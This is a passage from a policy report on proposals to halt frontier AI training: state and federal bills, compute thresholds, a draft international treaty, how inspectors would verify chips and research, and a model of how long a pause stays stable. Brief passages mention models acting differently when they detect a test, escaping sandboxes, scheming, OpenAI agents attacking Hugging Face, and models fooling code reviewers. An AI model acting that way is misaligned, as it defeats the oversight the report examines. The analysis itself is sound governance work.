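This calculation leaves out some consequences of being caught. Customers may leave, staff may resign, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over embarrassing documents. These could matter more to Larkfield than $1 million, which is one reason small fines can still be useful. But the calculation may also understate the gain. If six more weeks of training could secure a lasting lead worth $10 billion, Larkfield would come out ahead even if it were certain to be fined $600 million. A fine also comes after the breach, when a dangerous model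 may already have escaped. To prevent that, someone needs the power to stop the training run.

### Whether the laws punish candour

Laws that bind developers to their own promises may discourage them from promising much. Suppose Larkfield pledges to pause development if the risk of its model escaping reaches 1 in 1,000, while its rival Stonebridge says only that it will "consider appropriate measures". If both continue when the risk is 1 in 100, Larkfield has broken the law and Stonebridge probably hasn't. Larkfield's lawyers will tell it to copy Stonebridge's wording next year, and the public will learn less about both companies.

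Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits the objection, but Anthropic gave other reasons and had begun to loosen the pledge in 2024. California's small fines also weaken the objection, because a fine too low to stop a company from breaking a promise should not do much to deter it from making one.

Supporters of these laws can reply that a promise with no consequences is worth little to the public. SB 53 also protects statements made reasonably and in good faith, and it lets companies revise a promise that proves impractical if they explain why. Developers can't avoid the subject entirely, because their frameworks must describe their risk thresholds and how they apply safeguards.

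The reply addresses complete silence but not vague promises, which a legal minimum would deal with better. Under New York's original ban on releases that posed an unreasonable risk, Stonebridge could not have escaped liability by promising less than Larkfield. Companies would still have some reason to be cautious about promising more than the minimum, but the public would depend less on what they chose to promise.

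### The federal effort to override state laws

The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a single, lighter national standard. In 2025 Congress considered but dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones, according to CSIS. Government Technology reports that the money at risk includes funds Congress had approved for broadband. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state laws, including future ones.

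An executive order can't repeal a state law, but federal law overrides state law if Congress says so or a court finds that the two conflict. The order therefore told the FTC to explain how section 5 might conflict with state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers. The FTC published a draft in July 2026. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC argues that users expect accurate answers, so a developer that secretly distorts them to comply with a state's discrimination law deceives its customers, and a law that requires the deception may be invalid.

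The draft mainly targets Colorado's law on automated decisions about people. The draft would be hard to use against SB 53, which requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework but doesn't dictate what their models say. Arnold & Porter notes that laws requiring transparency or risk management can arguably coexist with truthful disclosure. The administration would probably need an act of Congress to remove the frontier safety laws.

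The best argument for a single national standard is partly democratic. Frontier models are sold nationwide, but Texans can't vote for the California legislators whose rules shape them. A single standard would also spare companies from following 50 different ones, though that burden is modest for now because the three state laws are nearly identical. OpenAI supports using those laws as the basis of a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

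The effect on pause promises would depend on what Congress replaced the state laws with. The federal scheme for reviewing new models, which Trump created by executive order in June 2026, is voluntary. If Congress overrode the states and passed nothing else, developers would no longer have a specific legal duty to follow their own frameworks, and the public would have to rely on the FTC and general consumer law. If Congress copied SB 53 instead, the duty would apply nationwide, but Illinois would probably lose its audits before the first one took place.

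## Bills that would let the US government halt training

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the Sanders–Casar bill that Data for Progress asked voters about, would go further than the state laws by letting a federal agency stop a training run. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the bill's pause on advanced AI development and its permanent ban on superintelligence. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department* (2026).

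### The pause and how it would end

The pause would cover any AI system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system while the pause lasted, and developers could not deploy those they had not yet released. (Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job.)

The pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could therefore keep a company from building or selling advanced AI by refusing it a charter,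 or block the release of a single model.

These conditions set no date for the end of the pause, and staffing a new agency can take a long time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later. The Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013, because Republican senators wanted to change the agency's structure first. If senators treated a secretary of artificial intelligence the same way, the pause could last for years even if training had become safer. A president who wanted to end the pause could also fill the posts quickly and issue weak rules, even if training were no safer than before.

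In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a halt to AI data centre construction that would end differently. Under the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), building could resume only after Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. That law would have to expressly end the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Requiring a second law would keep the decision with elected representatives, but a minority in the Senate could keep the moratorium in place by blocking that law.

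### What 10²⁵ operations covers

A common estimate of the computing power used in pretraining multiplies three numbers: the model's parameters (its weights), the tokens it reads, and six, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and read 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has estimated these figures for models whose developers did not release them. The table combines its estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 with calculations based on the other developers' own figures.

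| Model | Released | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The threshold would cover models far behind the frontier. By mid-2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models above the threshold. Read literally, the pause would also stop a university from fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, or a developer from retraining a released model to fix a security flaw.

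A frontier developer can now reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within days. Suppose Larkfield trains a model on 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ in 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. Reaching 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law, would take 29 days.

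### Superintelligence and its warning signs

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, defined it as AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The introduced bill requires AI to exceed human abilities across most domains, according to a press release reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency to Ban Artificial*. A model that equalled but did not surpass human professionals in most fields would fit the first definition but not the second. The bill also counts any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity as superintelligence, regardless of its other abilities.

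A second, much broader prohibition would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026), and the first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call mentions three others: helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. One such trait would make a system illegal, even if its developer used it only internally.

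Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw models already in use. It points out that the sponsors' press release describes current AI as able to automate research. It also cites METR, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because Anthropic used AI in its research.

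The objection is serious because a ban on the capacity to deceive could cover almost any chatbot, since a model that can write a liar's lines in a play can also write a lie. Casar, however, told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The sponsors could reply that they want developers to remove dangerous abilities from current models, and the department would supervise that work. But the bill would then need to set a limit for each ability. Otherwise judges would probably have to decide what "greatly accelerate" means, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A court can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give people fair warning.

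Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement. This would avoid arguments about deception, but the original bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it. Suppose Larkfield's AI designs every experiment for the next model, and an engineer spends 30 seconds approving each one. A ban on AI research without human involvement would allow this, but a ban on AI doing most of the work would not.

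### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

People who recklessly broke certain parts of the Sanders–Casar bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. A Larkfield manager could therefore be guilty without wanting to build superintelligence if they continued training a model after reading test results suggesting that it had a banned trait.

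According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, companies could face a "corporate death penalty" that would force them to dissolve, cancel their charters and permanently stop doing business. In the earlier example, Larkfield stood to gain $200 million from secret training. If it were worth $100 billion, even a 1 per cent chance of dissolution would be an expected loss of $1 billion, five times that gain.

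Very severe penalties can also backfire. A company that already faces dissolution for one illegal training run has little reason not to start a second, and its staff have a strong reason to destroy evidence. Prosecutors may hesitate to close a company whose software hospitals use. A range of penalties, starting with a large fine and an order to stop, would give a company that had broken the law a reason to report the violation.

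### Narrower federal proposals

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and fine developers that did not comply at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. According to CongressDocket's summary, the incidents the bill addresses include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and scheming, in which a model hides what it is trying to do. Developers would have to take part in the programme before releasing a model, but would not have to pass the tests.

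A U.S. Senate bill in the previous Congress would have created a federal reviewer, the AI Safety Review Office, in the Commerce Department. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would instead write the department's existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law. The discussion draft of his Great American AI Act, which the Office of Rep. Obernolte (2026) published in June, also defines a role for "independent verification organizations". In other proposals, this term means private bodies that the government authorises to check developers against safety standards. His approach is closer to the audits in Illinois than to the Sanders–Casar pause.

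Amodei's own proposals, made in June and on 30 November 2026, would let regulators block training and require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. The wait in Anthropic's own trial is only 14 days.

A fixed wait matters most if AI makes research very fast. Suppose Larkfield's newest model could build a better one in 30 days, and that model could do the same. Without a wait, Larkfield could produce about 12 generations in a year. A 60-day wait would lengthen each cycle to 90 days and allow four generations, and a 90-day wait would allow three. If each cycle already took a year, a 90-day wait would lengthen it by only a quarter. The rule would therefore slow runaway self-improvement much more than ordinary research. But Larkfield could keep using its previous model during the wait, and regulators would have to decide whether correcting an engineer's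 code counts as helping to build a successor.

| | Sanders–Casar bill | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Data centre moratorium | Amodei's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10²⁵ operations for the pause; superintelligence or a precursor trait for the ban | More than 10²⁶ operations | A new AI data centre | For the wait, a new model that could help build its successor |
| Who decides | Congress at first, then the new department | Energy Department, which runs the tests | Congress | Regulators |
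| What they can stop | Training and release | Release by a developer that refuses to take part | Construction and upgrades | Training; early use of a model to build the next one |
| Time limit | Until the department has staff and rules; none for the ban | None on a developer's duty to take part before release | Until Congress expressly ends it | 60 to 90 days for the wait |

Appeals would largely follow general administrative law. A company that was denied a charter could ask a court to overturn the decision as arbitrary or contrary to law. Congress rather than an agency would have imposed the initial pause, so a company challenging it would have to argue that the law was unconstitutional.

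The public could normally give input by commenting on the department's draft rules, but the department could disregard the comments after considering them. Democratic control would come through Congress, which alone could lift the permanent ban. None of these proposals requires the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement on Superintelligence demands.

### A reviewer that cannot refuse, or runs out of time

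Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, Larkfield could submit a model for testing, learn that it often escaped from isolated environments, and still release it legally. Officials would know about the danger but have no power to prevent it. The test would still be useful, because the government could warn power station operators and Congress could use the results to write stricter rules.

Giving the reviewer a veto that expires does not solve the problem. Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative later found to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly asked for more, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. The company withdrew its application in March 1962.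 That year Congress changed the law to require the FDA's approval before a new drug could go on sale.

An AI reviewer with a strict deadline might not be able to extend the review as Kelsey did. Suppose Larkfield submits a model with 2,000 pages of evidence and the regulator has 30 days to object. On day 25, an evaluator notices that the model behaves differently when it detects a test, which will take three weeks to investigate. If silence counts as permission, Larkfield may release the model on day 31 even though nobody has found it safe.

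If silence counts as refusal, the regulator can block a safe model by never deciding, and patients or customers may wait years for it. A law could avoid both results by letting the regulator extend the deadline once, with published reasons, and letting the developer ask a court to order a decision if the extension runs out. The regulator would also need enough staff and computing power to finish its tests. OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules raises the same two questions of whether the reviewer can block a release and what happens if it misses the deadline.

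Even a firm veto over release would come too late to prevent some harms. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. To prevent a similar attack, a regulator would need power over training, testing or internal deployment.

### Whether licensing protects established companies

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an agency serves the companies it regulates instead of the public. Sacks thought Anthropic was encouraging rules that would hurt start-ups.

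Licensing has protected established companies before. The Civil Aeronautics Board licensed airlines to fly between American states, and it admitted no new major airline between 1938 and 1978. New companies had to show that the public needed their service, and existing airlines could argue that it did not. A department that issued charters for advanced AI might face the same pressure from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

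The Sanders–Casar pause could also favour these companies from the first day. A developer with a powerful model on the market could apparently keep selling it, while a newcomer that had finished its first large model could not release it. If the pause lasted two years, the newcomer might run out of money.

However, the capture argument doesn't explain why frontier developers would want this bill, which would stop their next models and could dissolve their companies. It applies better to a modest licensing system that large companies could easily afford. Even then, the risk of capture depends on what the agency has to judge. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies that aircraft are safe without asking whether the market needs another manufacturer. Congress could similarly require an AI regulator to consider only safety, publish its reasons, and apply the same tests to every developer.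 Safety rules would still cost small companies proportionally more, but incumbents couldn't keep out a rival by arguing that the country has enough AI companies.

### China and the cost of pausing alone

Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. If he is right about the lead, the United States could stay ahead through a short pause but might not through a long one. If it had a nine-month lead and China continued at the same speed, a three-month pause would leave it six months ahead, and a twelve-month pause would put it three months behind. The Sanders–Casar pause has no end date, so nobody can calculate in advance how far it would set the United States back relative to China.

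The sponsors intend other countries to stop eventually too, and their bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. A ban that began only when China accepted a similar one would resolve their objection, but American developers could continue during the negotiations.

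How much the lost lead matters depends on whether anyone could control superintelligence. Falling behind China might be disastrous for the United States if the builder could control it. But if nobody could, building it first would not help, and a pause would at least remove one of the developers that might cause a catastrophe. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, takes both dangers seriously. He praised Sanders and Casar for confronting the risk but called for "a more measured approach" than their ban. He also wants an enforceable agreement with China.

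### Abuse of the power to stop research

A cabinet secretary would head the new department. The president could dismiss the secretary, and so could press them to approve a friend's training run and delay a critic's. This danger extends beyond the current president, because the department would probably outlast several administrations.

A court could overturn an unjustified refusal, but the developer might already have lost its customers during a delay of several months. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the department to publish its tests in advance, give written reasons, and face court review within weeks. A commission with members from both parties would be harder for one person to direct, but the Supreme Court has increasingly limited Congress's power to protect commissioners from dismissal.

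Developers might also claim that a ban on research violates free speech. In a 1999 case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that source code could be protected speech and that the government could not require a licence before its author published it. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. The government could reply that a training run is closer to operating a reactor than to publishing a book. That argument is easier to defend for a ban on 100,000-chip training runs than for a ban on possessing software, since a researcher may need a copy of a dangerous model to study how to make it safe.

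### Thresholds that age

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but it did not let officials stop a run. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can predict before a run begins whether it will exceed the threshold, while the model's abilities become clear only later.

The bill's threshold could miss capable models as better methods reduce the computing power needed to train them. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would halve four and a half times in three years, falling by a factor of about 23. A model that needs 10²⁵ operations today could then be built with about 4.4 × 10²³, far below the bill's threshold.

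The Sanders–Casar bill would let the secretary adjust the threshold every year. To keep covering models of the same ability, the secretary would have to cut it by almost two-thirds annually. Universities and small companies would lobby against each cut, because it would bring more of them under the bill. Companies would also have good reason to ask for a higher threshold if experience showed that today's models were harmless. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make changes slower, because Congress would have to approve a new definition.

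A ban on dangerous traits would not become outdated in the same way, but it would again require defining those traits. A law could require testing for models above the compute threshold and use the results to determine which training runs must stop. A dangerous model below the threshold would still go untested unless the regulator could also require tests for models below it.

### What the administration wants

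Trump opposes a pause. At the United Nations, he said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence That 'Could Kill Countless*. He may have meant AI in general, because he was also renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in government documents. The Standard reports that his Executive Order 14409 includes national security measures but rules out compulsory licensing of new models before release.

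The administration has promoted the same view abroad. In early September, all members of the G20, a group of major economies, endorsed principles against creating regulators specifically for AI, according to Forkast. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and a co-host of the meeting, said policymakers should not treat every emerging technology as a new kind of problem.

This warning is reasonable for AI used in banks or hospitals, which already have regulators, but no existing regulator is responsible for deciding whether a frontier training run may start. The administration has also been willing to restrict models when it sees a threat, as it did in June with the export-control directive on two of Anthropic's models.

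### The votes a halt would need

As of early December 2026, neither version of the Sanders–Casar bill had become law. The House had referred its version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate had referred its own to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in the new Congress, which meets on 3 January 2027 with Democratic majorities.

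Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for Democrats to put a pause, regulation and a superintelligence ban at the top of their agenda "on day 1". Casar told an interviewer in November that his skinny bill would be an important priority and might attract Republicans. Members of both parties have supported testing or oversight, though that does not commit them to a halt. Hawley, a Republican senator, has a bill that would make testing compulsory, and in September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

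To become law over Trump's opposition, a bill would have to pass these stages:

1. The House passes it by a simple majority.
2. Sixty of the 100 senators vote to end debate, unless the Senate changes its rules. A party with 51 seats needs nine votes from the other side.
3. Both chambers agree on the same text and send it to the president.
4. If he vetoes it, two-thirds of those voting in each chamber must override him. With everyone present, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators, so a party with 51 senators needs 16 more.

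Congress overrode only one of Trump's first-term vetoes, his veto of the annual defence bill, in January 2021. Supporters of a halt could attach a narrow measure to a defence bill that many Republicans want to pass, but they would need Republican votes to add it, and Trump could threaten to veto the whole bill.

Committees in a Democratic Congress can subpoena developers' records and question their staff under oath without the president's signature, and either chamber can refuse to pass a bill that would override the state safety laws. Congress could use these powers to find out what happened during a pause or to preserve existing duties, but not to order a company to stop training.

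## An international halt and how it would be verified

Congress could not order a Chinese company to stop training, even if it overrode Trump's veto. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government to prepare for an international slowdown. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", drew 1,134 signatures on the first day, including some from chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures a day later in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

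The letter's signatories asked for US support in developing "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They did not ask anyone to pause. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Their request does not specify what the tools are or who would decide to use them.

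OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. According to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the company said AI might one day accelerate the development of new models so much that the world would have to slow it down. He thinks governments that put off the groundwork will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. Endorsing the letter was easy for OpenAI because it doesn't oblige the company to slow down, even after the tools to do so exist.

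### A draft treaty

The most detailed public plan for such tools comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that favours a halt. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a draft treaty with a commentary on its articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its executive council, which other powerful states could join later. The draft sorts training runs by size:

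- **Above 10²⁴ operations:** banned.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** allowed with the coalition's approval and monitoring.
- **Below 10²²:** unrestricted.

The ban would begin at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the Sanders–Casar threshold. Nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, and training one on the scale of GPT-3, which dates from 2020, would need approval. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will produce a more capable model from the same number of operations each year. Other proposals are far looser. Aguirre's 2025 plan, for example, would ban training only above 10²⁷ operations, which no model in the previous section's table reached.

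Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the rate used in the previous section, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, they would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations and almost five years to reach 10²⁴.

The treaty would also ban some research, because better algorithms would otherwise weaken its compute limits, as they would the Sanders–Casar threshold. A single invention can weaken them suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold, or around two years of progress. The ban would cover research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines the treaty's checks, but not narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

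A government that broke the treaty would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and if these failed, other members could take stronger action to disrupt its project. The draft borrows much of its form from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining that treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. Scher and colleagues think even one such failure would be intolerable if it involved superintelligence, so members would also have to help stop non-members, or at least not obstruct efforts to stop them.

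The halt could last for decades. Possible conditions for ending it include years of success in solving alignment problems, expert agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. Governments could add others, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt anyone can know in advance that five years would be enough.

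They also concede that under the treaty people would miss out on useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspectors would see sensitive information. Critics fear that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a small group, perhaps fewer than ten people, could hold unrivalled power by controlling an obedient superintelligence. That reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is fairly close. If it is fifty years away, the surveillance would begin decades before the benefit.

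### Counting chips and finding data centres

A treaty to halt frontier AI development fails if a country can hide enough chips to break it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the problem into three tasks for inspectors: making sure new chips go to monitored data centres, finding existing chips, and preventing forbidden training inside the monitored centres. For each task, the paper looks for an "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold at which a measure stops working. This matters because the threshold has to fall as training methods improve, which allows smaller groups of chips to break the treaty.

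New chips are the easiest to control. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre. If they lost track, governments could halt production at a handful of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten found no cluster size at which tracking fails, though secret factories might become feasible if less advanced chips were one day enough.

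Finding chips that companies have already bought is much harder. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but had located only about 15 per cent of the total in specific data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for, ten times as many as Larkfield used for training in the earlier examples.

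Satellite images can reveal large data centres. In one open study, a classifier recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of detection at around 10,000 chips, below which a data centre looks much like other commercial buildings. They can't rule out that an owner could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Intelligence agencies may do better than a single public study.

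The draft treaty's limit is 16 chips, so inspectors can't enforce most of it by satellite. At the rate used above, 10,000 chips would exceed the treaty's ban threshold in under three days. For anything smaller, inspectors would have to rely on sales records, electricity data and informants. If every later chip was tracked, they would have to search thoroughly only once, when the treaty began, but they could never prove that they had found everything.

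### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors at a declared data centre need to tell whether its chips are running an existing model or training a new one. They could use cameras that reveal tampering, measure power use and network traffic, or install monitoring devices on the chips. They could also repeat part of a declared training run and compare the results. A match would be good evidence that the developer did the work it declared, but it would not show what chips elsewhere were doing.

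Some of these methods are not ready. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that chip monitoring has to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations before it could withstand an attack by a state. Inspectors would also have difficulty telling reinforcement learning from customer use, as described earlier.

Koopmanschap and Barten still think this task is solvable today, mainly because inspectors who remain in doubt can have the power cut and check that it stays off. Cutting the power would reliably stop training, but it would also stop hospitals and businesses from using the models those chips run. Better monitoring would therefore make a halt less disruptive as well as more trustworthy. Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's inspections. A rival government would be unlikely to accept an embedded evaluator chosen by the developer,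 and would probably insist on sending its own people.

### Checking research

Research leaves less to inspect than a data centre does. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 mechanisms that might help verify restrictions on it, but he says five of them would discourage forbidden work rather than detect it.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, international search warrants |
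| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, review of code by AI, review of papers before publication |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks of training runs for new methods, limits on which models chips can run |
| Spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Stopping the spread of AI that can do AI research |

Some of the mechanisms have worked in other fields. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. US inspectors have worked full time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Other precedents are less encouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory at short notice, but no country has ever done so. The CIA requires its staff to take lie-detector tests, although scientists have not established that these are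 reliable.

Early research is especially hard to detect. About half of the innovations behind two well-known models took very little computing power to develop, and Scher knows of no way to reliably find every group of chips capable of such work. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need larger groups of chips, which are easier to find.

The people who could advance frontier AI are also few enough to monitor. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands have the skills, and inspectors could interview many of them. Because most companies and investors obey the law, he guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative.

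These advantages would shrink if AI did most of the research, since models are easier to copy and hide than scientists. Monitoring these models would raise fewer privacy objections than monitoring human researchers, but inspectors could monitor only the models they knew about. If inspectors used AI to review code, they would have to confirm that every relevant program went through the review and that nobody had fooled the reviewing model.

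Scher acknowledges that some of his mechanisms are not ready and that others may prove undesirable. Universities would find it hard to accept censors who read papers before publication or software that monitors employees' screens. The mechanisms also give stronger evidence of violations than of compliance, since one whistleblower with documents can prove a breach, but a year of interviews that reveal no violations can't rule one out.

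### How long a pause would stay stable

Even good inspections might not sustain a long pause. In Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) asks whether each country would have time to respond if the other secretly resumed work.

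His model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. If the leader stops, diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the follower's catch-up time is

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the capability gap, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. The ratio δG/a compares the two sources of progress. When it is 3.9, diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress at first, and a six-month lead takes 12 months to close.

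If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but each keeps adding chips, and its computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that started cheating a year into the pause would have twice the capacity and would catch up in 8.6 months. After two years it would need 5.74 months, so the leader would have less than half the time to react, even though its lead would look the same.

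To find out when this time becomes too short, Gan assigns each government a payoff for each outcome. A government gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 0.6 if it pauses while the other cheats. This is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with monitoring added. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.

The calculation then has three steps:

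1. Suppose monitoring would detect cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and catching up takes w months. The chance of escaping detection is e^(−mw), so cheating is worth 1 + 2.2e^(−mw) on average. Complying is worth 2.5 and is at least as good when mw is 0.383 or more.
2. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056.
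3. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Below the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The catch-up time passes the critical threshold of 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the burdens of monitoring strong enough to deter cheating would outweigh the agreement's benefits for either side.

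The date depends on the values Gan gives to survival and strategic control, which he says are not based on evidence. He also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that a follower gains something decisive by overtaking the paused leader, even though in his simulation the leader would restart and still reach the most advanced level first. If racing is assumed to be much more dangerous, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to do so would not be credible.

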